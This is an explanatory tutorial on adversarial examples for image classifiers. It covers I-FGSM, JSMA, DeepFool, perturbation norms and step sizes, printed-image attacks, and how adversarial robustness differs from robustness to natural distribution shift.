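# Adversarial training with I-FGSM and JSMA examples, and its effect on robustness to attack and to natural distribution shift

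## What an adversarial example is, and the two kinds of robustness

Adversarial training is a method for making machine-learning classifiers harder to fool. At each step of training, the developer creates inputs that the current model tends to mislabel and trains the model to label them correctly. Two well-known algorithms for creating these inputs are the iterative fast gradient sign method (I-FGSM), which makes small changes to every feature of an input, and the Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA), which makes large changes to a few features. Both rely on derivatives of the classifier.

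Researchers often use "robust" both for a classifier that withstands adversarial examples and for one that stays accurate on ordinary data from a new hospital, camera or website. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, noted that attack research had become so popular that the literature often used "adversarial robustness" and "robustness" interchangeably. But a model can have either kind of robustness without the other, because the two are defined differently.

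### Scores, losses and derivatives

A classifier is a function F that takes a list x of n numbers, the features, and returns m scores, one for each class. In a greyscale photograph, the features are the pixel intensities, usually on a scale from 0 to 1. Most neural-network classifiers end in a softmax, which converts the raw scores (logits) into positive numbers that sum to 1. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) treats these numbers as probabilities, as is standard, and uses the most probable class as the label.

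The loss measures how badly the scores fit the true label. The usual cross-entropy loss equals −log F_y(x), where F_y(x) is the probability that the network assigns to the true class y. If that probability falls from 0.7 to 0.3, the loss rises from 0.36 to 1.20. Training lowers the loss by adjusting the weights (the network's internal parameters) while the data stay fixed, whereas an attacker adjusts the input while the weights stay fixed. To do this, the attacker needs the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, which consists of n derivatives, one per feature. Each derivative is the rate at which the loss rises as that feature increases. Backpropagation, the procedure that computes the derivatives used in training, also computes these.

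The Jacobian is the m-by-n matrix whose entry in row i and column j is the derivative of class i's score with respect to feature j, so it records how changing each feature raises or lowers each class's score. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings*, call it the "forward derivative" and illustrate it on a tiny network trained to compute the logical AND of two inputs. That network has a single output, so its Jacobian has only two entries. A plot of the derivative for the second input shows the network's decision boundary, the set of inputs at which the predicted label changes, in this case between 0 and 1. Changing the second input alone can move a point across this boundary.

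Under cross-entropy loss, the input gradient is row y of the Jacobian of the probabilities, multiplied by −1/F_y(x). The basic form of I-FGSM therefore uses only each feature's effect on the true class's probability. JSMA also uses the rows for the other classes, which lets it steer an input towards a class the attacker chooses.

### Small changes, and how to measure them

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered slightly so that a classifier mislabels it, while its true label stays the same. An unaltered photograph that the classifier gets wrong is not an adversarial example. "Fooling images", such as a field of noise that a network labels as a television, don't count either, because they have no true class. *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) uses the term "adversarial images" more broadly, for everything its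 attacks produce, including images that the classifier still labels correctly.

No algorithm can check directly that the true label has stayed the same, so attackers cap the size of the change and presume that a person would still give the same label to any input changed by less than the cap. This cap is called the perturbation budget, written epsilon, and it must be stated together with a norm, the rule for measuring the size of the change. The three common norms are l-infinity, the largest change to any single feature; l2, the Euclidean length of the change; and l0, the number of features that changed.

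Take an image of four pixels, x = (0.2, 0.5, 0.9, 0.1), and change it to (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.1). The change is (0.3, 0, −0.4, 0). Its l-infinity size is 0.4, its l2 size is the square root of 0.09 + 0.16, or 0.5, and its l0 size is 2. A change that moves all four pixels by a tenth comes out quite differently:

| Change to the four pixels | l-infinity | l2 | l0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.3, 0, −0.4, 0) | 0.4 | 0.5 | 2 |
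| (0.1, −0.1, 0.1, −0.1) | 0.1 | 0.2 | 4 |

An l-infinity budget of 0.1 allows a change of up to 0.1 to each of four pixels, but not a larger change to one or two of them. An l0 budget of two features allows the larger change but not the change to all four pixels. I-FGSM works under an l-infinity budget and JSMA under an l0 budget, so a defence tuned to one attack may not work against the other.

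A budget that is sensible for one dataset can be far too large for another. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) allowed every pixel to change by 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1 in MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, because each pixel encodes little more than "ink" or "no ink" and people read the altered digits easily. On a photograph with intensities from 0 to 255, the same fraction would be about 64. Kurakin and colleagues stopped at 16 for most of their experiments with photographs, because changes up to that size look like faint noise if they show at all. Even with a sensible epsilon, the norm only approximates how similar two images look to people, and Carlini and Wagner acknowledge that none of the three norms matches human perception perfectly.

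### What the attacker knows and wants

In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's architecture and weights and can compute any derivative. I-FGSM and JSMA are both white-box methods, though neither needs the training data. In a black-box attack, the attacker sees only the model's outputs, which may be scores or just a label. In both cases, the attacker acts after training has finished and can alter inputs but not the model. The survey *Adversarial Examples* (Yuan, He and colleagues, 2017) states this assumption explicitly. Poisoning the training data is a separate subject.

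Hiding a model's weights gives limited protection, because an example that one network mislabels will often fool another with a different architecture or training set. This property is called transferability. An attacker can therefore query the hidden model, train a substitute on its outputs, and use examples that fool the substitute to attack the hidden model. Kurakin and colleagues demonstrated transfer on a phone app for image recognition. They printed a photograph of a washing machine and copies altered without access to the app's model, then viewed the prints through the phone's camera. The app recognised the clean print as a washer but misclassified altered copies. This is a good reason to test defences against white-box attackers even when the deployed weights will be secret.

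An untargeted attacker wants any wrong label, while a targeted attacker wants a particular one. Untargeted attacks are easier, but their successes can be trivial. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, an untargeted attack may only change the label from one breed of sled dog to another. With two classes, the two kinds of attack are the same because there is only one wrong label.

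Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs that the classifier labels correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it still labels correctly under a stated attack and budget. Goodfellow and colleagues tested logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, on telling handwritten 3s from 7s. Its clean accuracy was 98.4%, and its robust accuracy was 1% when images were altered within an l-infinity budget of 0.25. Their attack finds the exact worst-case change for a linear model, but an attack on a deep network may miss adversarial examples that exist, so the measured robust accuracy is only an upper bound on worst-case accuracy.

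### Attack, corruption and natural shift

A test image can differ from the training images in three ways that matter here.

The best-known attacked image is a photograph of a panda, which GoogLeNet, an image classifier from Google, labelled correctly. Goodfellow and colleagues then shifted each pixel value by 0.007, which corresponds to the smallest step in an 8-bit image file, using GoogLeNet's own gradient to choose the direction of each shift. GoogLeNet labelled the altered image a gibbon with high confidence.

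A photograph with artificial fog rendered over it is an example of a corrupted image. Fog is one of 15 corruptions in Hendrycks and Dietterich's ImageNet-C benchmark, along with snow, motion blur, sensor noise and others, each at five levels of severity. The fog may alter the pixels far more than any attacker's budget would allow, but nobody chose it to fool a classifier.

A natural distribution shift is a difference between training and test data that arises from how people collected the data, without any editing of the inputs. For example, a classifier may have to identify an animal in a photograph from a camera trap that supplied no training images. Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *WILDS*, assembled ten datasets with shifts of this general kind, including about 203,000 wildlife photographs from 323 cameras and tissue slides from five hospitals. Even a subtle shift can reduce accuracy.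 Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, collected a new ImageNet test set from the same website, Flickr, and from a similar period, using the original labelling instructions. The accuracy of ResNet-152, a widely used network, fell from 78.3% on the old test set to 67.0% on the new one. With 10,000 new images, chance could account for about one percentage point of that drop. Recht and colleagues attributed the drop to slightly harder images, and found little evidence that years of tuning on the old test set had caused it.

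Papers group these shifts differently. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) calls both attacks and corruptions "synthetic" shifts, because both modify an existing image. Hendrycks and Dietterich separate the two. They define corruption robustness as the expected accuracy over corruptions drawn at roughly their real-world frequency, and adversarial robustness as the minimum accuracy over all changes within a small budget. Natural shifts, like corruptions, don't depend on the classifier. Unlike attacks and corruptions, they involve new photographs, with no originals from which to measure a change.

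### Why one kind of robustness does not imply another

As a toy case, suppose each image has one feature, its brightness. Images of class A have brightness 0.20 and images of class B have 0.80. An attacker can change the brightness by up to 0.10, and a new camera brightens every image by 0.15.

A classifier that labels everything below 0.32 as A and everything else as B has a robust accuracy of 100%, because an attacker can raise 0.20 only to 0.30 and lower 0.80 only to 0.70. With the new camera, however, class A is at 0.35, so the classifier gets every image of that class wrong.

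Now suppose the threshold is at 0.50, but the classifier wrongly labels values between 0.24 and 0.26 as B. It is perfectly accurate on images from both cameras, because none of them has a value in that range. But an attacker can get an image mislabeled as B by raising its value from 0.20 to 0.25.

Robustness to attack concerns only a small neighbourhood around each input like those in the training data, not the classifier's behaviour elsewhere. Accuracy on corrupted or newly collected images is an average over the images that happen to occur, so it can be high even if each image has a few misclassified points close to it. One kind of robustness implies the other only where one set of changes contains the other. For example, a classifier that withstands every l-infinity change of up to epsilon also withstands a faint brightening that moves no pixel by more than epsilon, but not necessarily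 fog, which changes pixels by more than that.

Real networks are much more vulnerable to crafted changes than to random noise. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) found in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* that accuracy was still 51% on images with random noise of standard deviation 1, while far smaller crafted changes reduced it to zero. Training on random noise helps only a little. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a network on digits with noise as large as the attacker's changes, and it still misclassified 86.2% of attacked images, compared with 89.4% for a network trained without noise. The effects of random pixel changes on the score mostly cancel, while crafted pixel changes all move it in the same direction.

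Training against attack might still repair a weakness that also hurts on new data, but that has to be tested by experiment. The early evidence was mixed. Hendrycks and Dietterich reported that one defence, adversarial logit pairing, brought substantial gains on common perturbations even though attackers had already defeated it. Taori and colleagues tested 204 ImageNet models and saw little or no transfer from synthetic to natural robustness in most cases. Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2019), in *Are Adversarial Robustness and Common Perturbation Robustness Independent Attributes?*, called robustness to attack and robustness to common perturbations independent. They tested only two networks on a five-class subset of ImageNet, which is too little to support so general a claim, but their practice of always naming the perturbation along with the robustness is worth copying.

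### Where the two attacks came from

People were evading classifiers long before deep learning. Spammers added characters to their messages to get past filters, and in 2004 Dalvi and colleagues modelled this as a game between a classifier and an adversary. In 2013 Biggio and colleagues used gradients to attack several kinds of model, including a small neural network, but a person could easily see the changes they made to images of digits.

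Szegedy and colleagues coined the term "adversarial example", also in 2013. They searched for the smallest l2 change that would give an image a chosen wrong label, and a network classified a slightly altered picture of a vehicle as an ostrich. The search required a slow optimisation for every image, which Goodfellow and colleagues replaced in 2014 with the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), a single step that moves every feature by epsilon in the direction that raises the loss. JSMA followed in 2015. Papernot and colleagues used it to turn handwritten digits into chosen other digits with 97.10% success while changing 4.02% of the features on average, or about 32 of an image's 784 pixels. In 2016 Kurakin and colleagues introduced I-FGSM as the "basic iterative method". It repeats the FGSM step at a smaller size and clips the result after each step so that no feature moves more than epsilon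 from its original value.

Goodfellow and colleagues also proposed that a single step works so well because networks behave almost linearly, and in a linear model with thousands of features, thousands of tiny changes add up to a large one. In 2016, Carlini and Wagner still thought this hypothesis seemed true, but later measurements count against it. If it were right, an image and its FGSM counterpart should lie in the same region of input space, where the network is exactly linear. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that they lie in different regions, and that the network is markedly less linear along the FGSM direction than along a random one.

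## Which direction to move an input to reach the decision boundary

An attacker who has the gradient of the loss at an input can predict roughly what any small change to that input will do. Write g₁, …, gₙ for the derivatives and δ₁, …, δₙ for the changes to the n features. The first-order expansion of the loss L is

L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + … + gₙδₙ.

To predict how much a function's output will change, we multiply its derivative with respect to each feature by the change in that feature, then add the results. The prediction is exact for a linear function, and for a smooth one it improves as the change to the input shrinks. The attacker wants to make this sum as large as possible within a limit on the size of the input change, and the best choice depends on the norm used to measure that size.

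Under an l-infinity budget, the attacker moves every feature by the full epsilon, upwards if its derivative is positive and downwards if it is negative, so the change is epsilon × sign(g). Even a feature with a tiny derivative moves the full distance, because the budget limits each feature separately.

An l2 budget limits the total squared change across all features, so changing a feature with a small derivative leaves less of the budget for features with larger derivatives. The sum of each feature's change times its derivative is largest when the overall change points in the same direction as the gradient, so each feature moves in proportion to its derivative.

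If the attacker may change only one feature, and every feature can change by the same amount, the best choice is the feature whose derivative has the largest absolute value. Limiting the l1 norm, the sum of the absolute changes, leads to the same choice, because a change of a given l1 size has the most effect when it is made entirely to that feature. This is useful because finding the smallest set of features to change to fool a deep network is NP-hard, meaning that nobody knows an efficient exact method. *SparseFool* (Modas, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2018) minimises the l1 norm instead.

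I-FGSM and JSMA both move an input toward the decision boundary, but under different limits. I-FGSM repeats the l-infinity step, which limits how much any one feature changes. JSMA repeats a version of the few-feature step, which limits how many features change, and picks features in pairs.

### The distance to a linear boundary

A linear classifier with two classes computes a score, w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ + b, and assigns class A when the score is positive and class B when it is negative. The margin is the score's distance from zero. To change the label, an attacker must change the input enough to move the score to the other side of zero. The smallest change that brings the score to zero has a size equal to the margin divided by the most that a change of size 1 can move the score.

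That divisor is the dual norm of the weights. For an l-infinity budget it is the sum of the absolute weights, for l2 it is their Euclidean length, and for l1 it is the largest absolute weight. *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues, 2018) applies the same rule to the loss. To first order, an attack raises the loss by epsilon times the dual norm of the gradient.

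Suppose the weights are (4, −1, 1, 0.5) and the margin is 1.3. The absolute weights sum to 6.5, their Euclidean length is about 4.27, and the largest is 4. The three best changes are then:

| Limit | Calculation | Change to the four features | l-infinity | l2 | l0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| l-infinity | 1.3 / 6.5 | (−0.2, 0.2, −0.2, −0.2) | 0.2 | 0.4 | 4 |
| l2 | 1.3 / 4.27 | (−0.285, 0.071, −0.071, −0.036) | 0.285 | 0.304 | 4 |
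| One feature | 1.3 / 4 | (−0.325, 0, 0, 0) | 0.325 | 0.325 | 1 |

All three changes land exactly on the boundary, and each is the smallest by its own measure. The one-feature change is small here only because one weight is much larger than the others. If all four weights had magnitude 1.625, their magnitudes would still sum to 6.5 and an l-infinity change of 0.2 would still suffice, but a single feature would have to move by 0.8. Two models can therefore be equally vulnerable to I-FGSM but differ greatly in their vulnerability to JSMA.

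With more than two classes, each incorrect class needs its own calculation. The score becomes the true class's score minus the incorrect class's score, and the weights become the difference between their two rows of the Jacobian.

### Where the estimate goes wrong

Real features have a limited range. Suppose the four features above are pixels on a scale from 0 to 1, with values (0.1, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5). The first can fall by only 0.1, which lowers the score by 0.4 and leaves 0.9. An l-infinity attacker must now move the other three pixels by 0.36 each. Changing one pixel is no longer enough, and an attacker who wants to change as few as possible must change at least three, for example by lowering the first to 0, raising the second to 1 and lowering the third by 0.4. If the margin were above 1.65, no valid image would reach the boundary.

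These limits matter far more for sparse changes than for dense ones, because a sparse attack relies on moving a few pixels a long way. Modas and colleagues attacked VGG-16, an ImageNet classifier, with an l1 method that ignored the valid range of pixel values. It fooled the network on almost every image by changing 0.037% of the pixels on average, but the success rate dropped to 13% when they clipped the results to valid values. Their own method, SparseFool, changes the feature with the largest weight until the input reaches the estimated boundary or the feature reaches its limit. If the feature reaches its limit first, the method goes on to the feature with the next largest weight. When no valid point lies on the estimated boundary, the attack in *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019) moves the input to the valid point closest to that boundary.

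Curvature is a separate source of error. Many networks use rectified linear units, which output their input when it is positive and zero otherwise. Such a network is piecewise linear, and its gradient jumps wherever a unit switches on or off. Suppose the margin is 1 and falls at a rate of 1 along some direction, so the estimated distance to the boundary is 1. If a unit switches after 0.5, the boundary is at 2.5 if the rate drops to 0.25 and at 0.75 if it rises to 2.

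Even in a linear model, the gradient of the loss may not point to the nearest decision boundary. With two classes it does, under the l2 norm. With more classes, the cross-entropy gradient is a sum of the directions towards all the other classes, weighted by their probabilities. The most probable of these classes may not have the nearest boundary, so the largest weight can go to a direction other than the shortest one.

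For example, suppose the true class leads class B by 1, and this lead falls by 1 for each unit increase in the first feature. It leads class C by 3, and this lead falls by 6 for each unit increase in the second feature. The boundary with B is then at distance 1 and the boundary with C at distance 0.5. But B is about seven times as probable as C, so the loss gradient points more towards B than C. An attacker who follows this gradient in a straight line reaches C after an l2 move of 0.79, compared with 0.5 by the shortest route.

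### DeepFool, which looks for the nearest boundary

*DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) introduces an attack that addresses the last two problems. At the current input, the attack computes the margin divided by the dual norm for every rival class and picks the class with the smallest result. It moves the input to that class's estimated boundary, recomputes all the gradients there, and repeats until the label changes. Because the input can land exactly on the boundary, the last step lengthens the total change by 2% to push it across.

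In the curvature example where the rate drops to 0.25, DeepFool first moves the input to 1, where a margin of 0.375 remains. Dividing that margin by the new rate gives a second move of 1.5, which reaches the boundary at 2.5. On real networks, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found that fewer than three rounds were usually enough.

DeepFool searches for the smallest change that alters the label, whereas I-FGSM searches for a change that produces a large loss within a fixed perturbation budget. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) cautions that moving an input the model already misclassifies to the nearest boundary may correct the label.

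On GoogLeNet, DeepFool's changes averaged 0.19% of the image's Euclidean length, compared with 4.7% for FGSM, the single-step method. This comparison favors DeepFool, partly because it fitted its change to each image, while FGSM had to use one epsilon for the whole dataset, large enough to fool the network on 90% of the images. FGSM is also an l-infinity attack, so Euclidean length is the wrong measure for it. When Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues compared the two under l-infinity, on smaller networks, FGSM's changes were only about two to three times as large as DeepFool's. DeepFool is not guaranteed to find the smallest change, so the size of its change is an upper bound on the distance to the boundary.

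JSMA doesn't find the smallest change either. SparseFool uses DeepFool to locate the boundary. JSMA changed 2.9 times as many pixels as SparseFool on MNIST and 2.4 times as many on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. Modas and colleagues counted any wrong label as a success, but JSMA steered each image towards a randomly chosen class, which put it at a disadvantage.

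### Why tiny changes can be enough

A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 features. Suppose a linear score gives every feature a weight of size 0.01, and the attacker may change each feature by up to 8/255, a common limit. Changing one feature can then move the score by about 0.0003. Changing every feature in the direction of its weight's sign moves the score by 3,072 × 0.01 × 8/255, or about 0.96. Changes of the same size with random signs would typically move it by only 0.017.

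According to the linearity argument of Goodfellow and colleagues, if n features have weights of average size m, changing each feature by at most epsilon can move the score by up to epsilon × m × n. This maximum grows with n even though the limit on each feature stays the same. They applied the argument to deep networks because designers choose nearly linear units to make the networks easier to train.

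Goodfellow and colleagues had some evidence that networks behave linearly. As they moved a digit along the FGSM direction, the network's logits followed nearly straight lines with a few bends, and the wrong label persisted over a wide range of epsilon. Adversarial examples therefore seem to fill broad regions, which would help explain why they transfer between models. The researchers also gave a linear classifier examples crafted against a deep network. When both models were wrong, they chose the same wrong class 84.6% of the time, compared with 54.3% for a radial basis function network, which responds strongly only near certain stored points. On these numbers, linear behaviour could explain much of the transfer, though not all of it.

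Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found that the attack's effect grows with the square root of n rather than with n. Developers usually start training with smaller weights when a unit has more inputs, so that signals keep a steady size from layer to layer, and typical weights therefore shrink with the square root of n. If the image above had four times as many features, the weights would halve and the shift would double to about 1.9. The researchers proved this growth for most common architectures before training. In their experiments, it persisted after training unless the regularisation (a penalty that keeps the model simple or smooth) was strong.

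*A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (Tanay and Griffin, 2016) rejected the argument altogether. Tanay and Griffin pointed out that the score of the unaltered image also grows with n if weights and pixels keep their usual sizes, so the relative effect of the attack stays the same. To test this, they enlarged images of handwritten 3s and 7s from 28 × 28 to 200 × 200 pixels and trained a linear classifier on each version. Fooling either classifier on 99% of test images took a change of about 0.16 per pixel.

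## How to craft examples with I-FGSM

FGSM uses a single gradient, which may point the wrong way well before the features have moved by the full epsilon. I-FGSM takes smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each one.

### The algorithm

The attacker needs an image x with its true label y, a budget epsilon, a step size alpha and a number of steps T. With pixel values from 0 to 255, the procedure is:

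1. Start from the original image, x₀ = x.
2. Compute the gradient g of the loss J(xₜ, y) at the current image xₜ. This takes one forward and one backward pass through the network.
3. Move every feature by alpha in the direction that raises the loss: x′ = xₜ + alpha × sign(g).
4. Clip the result. A feature that began at v must stay between max(0, v − epsilon) and min(255, v + epsilon).
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the label changes or T steps have passed.

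With an epsilon of 8, a pixel that began at 100 can end between 92 and 108, and one that began at 250 can end between 242 and 255. These limits are always measured from the original image, not from the result of the previous step. Step 3 uses only the sign of each derivative because that is the best move under an l-infinity budget. A feature whose derivative is exactly zero does not change.

I-FGSM with a single step and alpha equal to epsilon is the same as FGSM. I-FGSM with a random starting point is usually called projected gradient descent (PGD). Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition*, consider that name confusing, because it already refers to a more general optimisation method and because I-FGSM without a random start projects in the same way. Papers still differ on whether PGD includes a random start. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision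 in Open Foundation Models* (2025) describes PGD as the standard benchmark attack and gives it a random start, whereas Doldo, Everett and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent*, use the name for a version that starts from the original image. Reproducing a PGD result therefore requires knowing where the attack started.

### A worked example

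Suppose an input has two features and the loss is J = x₁ + x₂ − 4x₁x₂. The original input is (0, 0), epsilon is 0.5 and alpha is 0.125. The derivative of J is 1 − 4x₂ with respect to x₁ and 1 − 4x₁ with respect to x₂. The highest loss within the budget is 1, at the corners (0.5, −0.5) and (−0.5, 0.5).

At the centre, both derivatives equal 1. FGSM therefore raises both features by 0.5 and ends at (0.5, 0.5), where J = 0, the same as at the start. I-FGSM moves to (0.125, 0.125) and then to (0.25, 0.25), where J = 0.25. Both derivatives are zero there, so I-FGSM stalls. This point is a saddle, where the loss falls if both features move in the same direction and rises if they move in opposite directions.

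If I-FGSM starts from (0.05, 0) instead, it reaches one of the best corners in eight steps:

| Step | Point | J |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0.05, 0) | 0.05 |
| 1 | (0.175, 0.125) | 0.2125 |
| 2 | (0.3, 0.25) | 0.25 |
| 3 | (0.3, 0.125) | 0.275 |
| 4 | (0.425, 0) | 0.425 |
| 5 | (0.5, −0.125) | 0.625 |
| 6 | (0.5, −0.25) | 0.75 |
| 7 | (0.5, −0.375) | 0.875 |
| 8 | (0.5, −0.5) | 1 |

At step 2, the first feature has passed 0.25, which makes the second feature's derivative negative, so the second feature reverses direction. At step 5, clipping limits the first feature to 0.5, when it would otherwise have reached 0.55.

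This is the reason to use a random start, which shifts each feature by a random amount between −epsilon and epsilon before the first step. But one random start may not be enough. From (0.05, 0.01), the attack reaches (0.3, 0.26), where both derivatives are negative, and steps back to (0.175, 0.135), where both are positive. It then alternates between these two points forever. With this step size, one random start in eight ends in such a loop, so five independent starts would all fail about once in 33,000 attempts. A step a quarter of the size also avoids the loop from (0.05, 0.01), but the attack then needs 31 steps to reach the corner.

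On real networks, the benefit of a random start varies. According to Kurakin and colleagues' competition report, a random start can significantly improve I-FGSM. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* describes R+FGSM, which takes a small random step and then spends the rest of the budget on one gradient step. Against an adversarially trained Inception v3 ImageNet classifier, R+FGSM was stronger than two steps of I-FGSM. A random step should not beat a gradient step, so this suggests that the gradient near the original image was misleading. In long runs, the gain can be very small. Doldo and colleagues added random restarts to attacks of up to 500 steps on seven defended models, and measured robust accuracy fell by at most 0.34 percentage points.

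### Step size and number of steps

If alpha × T is less than epsilon, the attack cannot change any feature by the full budget. Ten steps of 0.01 move a feature by at most 0.1, even if the budget is 0.3. *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* (2026) found that, on network-traffic data, PGD was weaker than FGSM at an alpha of 0.01 and overtook it only when alpha reached about 0.05. The paper attributes this to the way such tabular data is normalised, but taking too few steps, or steps that are too small, would also weaken an attack on images.

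Its recommended fix is to set alpha to epsilon divided by T. A feature can then only just reach the edge, and only if every step moves it in the same direction. On a curved loss, a feature may change direction, so the steps need to add up to more than epsilon. In the example above, eight steps of 0.0625 from (0.05, 0) end at (0.4875, 0), where J is only 0.49, because the second feature moved up for four steps and back down for four.

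In their 2016 experiments, Kurakin and colleagues set the step size alpha to 1 on the 0 to 255 scale and the number of steps T to the smaller of epsilon + 4 and 1.25 × epsilon. This gives 10 steps at an epsilon of 8 and 20 steps at an epsilon of 16, in both cases a quarter more than a feature needs to move by epsilon. They chose this rule heuristically, partly to keep the amount of computation manageable.

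A run of 20 steps is short by current standards. *Margin-Drop Coordinates for Cross-Budget Robustness Evaluation* (2026) compares 10 and 100 steps of PGD, with five restarts each, on 42 image encoders (networks that turn an image into a list of features). Increasing the steps from 10 to 100 lowered measured robustness by 27.7 percentage points for ViT-B/16, a widely used vision transformer, but by only 1.7 points for DINO ViT-B/16, which has the same architecture but was trained without labels. A step count that is enough for one model may therefore be far too low for another, even one with the same architecture.

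It is also not safe to stop just because the loss has levelled off. In *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026), the average loss rises early in the 20 steps and then flattens. But an average over many images can flatten while a few of them are still moving toward the decision boundary. A better check is to multiply the number of steps by ten and see whether robust accuracy falls.

### The loss and the pixel scale

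The usual loss is cross-entropy with the true label. For one-step attacks on adversarially trained models, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, advise using the model's predicted label instead. A single step that depends on the true label leaves a simple pattern in the image, and a model trained on such images can learn to predict the label from that pattern. The effect disappeared with an iterative attack, so I-FGSM can safely use the true label.

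Epsilon and alpha must be on the same scale as the pixels. An epsilon of 16 on the 0 to 255 scale is 16/255, or about 0.063, on the 0 to 1 scale. If a program uses pixels from 0 to 1 and epsilon is set to 8, the attack can replace the whole image.

Many networks also standardise their inputs by subtracting a mean from each colour channel and dividing by a standard deviation. If that deviation is 0.25, a change of 8/255 becomes about 0.125 in the standardised values. The simplest solution is to treat standardisation as the network's first layer, so the attack steps and clips in ordinary pixel values. Saving the result as an 8-bit file rounds every value, so the attacker should rerun the classifier on the saved file.

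### Steering towards a chosen class

To steer an image towards a target class, the attacker computes the loss with the target's label and steps in the direction that lowers it:

xₜ₊₁ = clip(xₜ − alpha × sign(gradient of J(xₜ, target))).

The starting point, clipping and choice of alpha stay the same.

In a version called the iterative least-likely-class method, Kurakin and colleagues targeted the class to which the network gave the lowest probability for the original image. A good classifier's least probable class usually has little in common with the true one, so a successful attack causes a serious mistake, such as labelling a dog as an aeroplane.

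### One step against many on ImageNet

In 2016, Kurakin and colleagues ran FGSM, I-FGSM and the least-likely-class method on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images, using Inception v3 and values of epsilon from 2 to 128. Even at an epsilon of 2, FGSM roughly halved the classifier's accuracy. Raising epsilon further made little difference until it passed 32. Accuracy fell almost to zero at 128, but changes that large also made the images unrecognisable to people. I-FGSM produced better adversarial images than FGSM below an epsilon of about 48 and stopped improving beyond that.

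*Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* gives exact accuracies for ordinarily trained Inception v3 models on the same 50,000 images:

| Attack | Clean | Epsilon 2 | Epsilon 4 | Epsilon 8 | Epsilon 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 76.8% | 40.7% | 39.0% | 37.9% | 36.7% |
| I-FGSM | 78.3% | 31.4% | 28.1% | 26.4% | 25.9% |
| Iterative least-likely-class | 78.3% | 23.3% | 5.5% | 1.8% | 0.7% |

The model in the FGSM row had trained for less time, which explains its lower clean accuracy.

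In the last two rows, at an epsilon of 16, I-FGSM left 25.9% of images correctly classified and the least-likely-class method left 0.7%. This gap is surprising because I-FGSM is untargeted and should have the easier task, since an image that reaches the least likely class also counts as a success for an untargeted attack. Nearly all the images that I-FGSM left correctly classified therefore had adversarial examples within the budget that it did not find.

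One possible reason is that when a network is almost certain of the true class, the cross-entropy loss for that class is nearly flat, and some derivatives may round to zero. The loss for an improbable target class is steep at the same point. Kurakin and colleagues did not test this explanation. Whatever the cause, anyone measuring robustness should also run a targeted attack.

### Printing and photographing the images

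Kurakin and colleagues next tested whether Inception v3 would still misclassify the altered images when given photographs of them. They printed clean and altered images on an office printer, photographed the pages with a phone, and cropped each picture with software. They held the phone by hand under ordinary indoor light and did not carefully control the angle or distance.

Their main measure was the destruction rate. They took the images that the network labelled correctly when clean but mislabelled when altered, and counted the share that it labelled correctly once the altered version was photographed. A high rate means that photographing the images often undid the attack. Each test used 102 images. They picked the images at random for one set of tests, and for the other they picked images that the network labelled correctly when clean but mislabelled with at least 80% confidence when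 altered.

| Attack | Images | Epsilon 2 | Epsilon 4 | Epsilon 8 | Epsilon 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | Random | 61.1% | 46.7% | 33.3% | 12.5% |
| FGSM | Selected | 49.5% | 32.4% | 14.6% | 5.1% |
| I-FGSM | Random | 71.7% | 52.4% | 52.1% | 40.4% |
| I-FGSM | Selected | 80.8% | 77.5% | 64.7% | 60.0% |
| Least-likely-class | Random | 82.1% | 90.3% | 86.3% | 72.2% |
| Least-likely-class | Selected | 93.1% | 91.9% | 88.9% | 87.5% |

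Photographing the images reversed the ranking of the attacks. On the random images at an epsilon of 16, the network's accuracy on the digital files was 36.3% under FGSM, 28.4% under I-FGSM and 1.0% under the least-likely-class method. On the photographs, it was 36.4%, 49.0% and 60.0%, respectively. With so few images, a difference of ten points could be due to chance, but the order of the attacks is the same in every column of the table.

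Kurakin and colleagues attribute this to the finer changes that iterative attacks make, which a camera destroys more easily. FGSM moves almost every pixel by the full epsilon, in a direction that tends to raise the loss over a wide region. I-FGSM recalculates the direction at each step, and some pixels end up changed by much less than epsilon. The result can depend on a precise combination of pixel values, which printing, photographing and cropping disturb. Consistent with this explanation, selecting images for high confidence in the wrong label made the FGSM set more robust to these disturbances but the I-FGSM set less robust, perhaps because I-FGSM reached that confidence through especially delicate combinations.

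A follow-up test on 1,000 images supports this explanation. Changing brightness or contrast, which leaves the pattern of differences between pixels largely intact, undid less than 5% of FGSM and I-FGSM attacks. Blur, noise and JPEG compression, which disturb fine detail, undid up to 80% or 90% of the iterative attacks.

These rates are for an attack that doesn't account for the camera. An attacker who expects a camera can include it in the optimisation. For physical attacks, *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* recommends expectation over transformation, which raises the average loss over many randomly transformed copies of the image.

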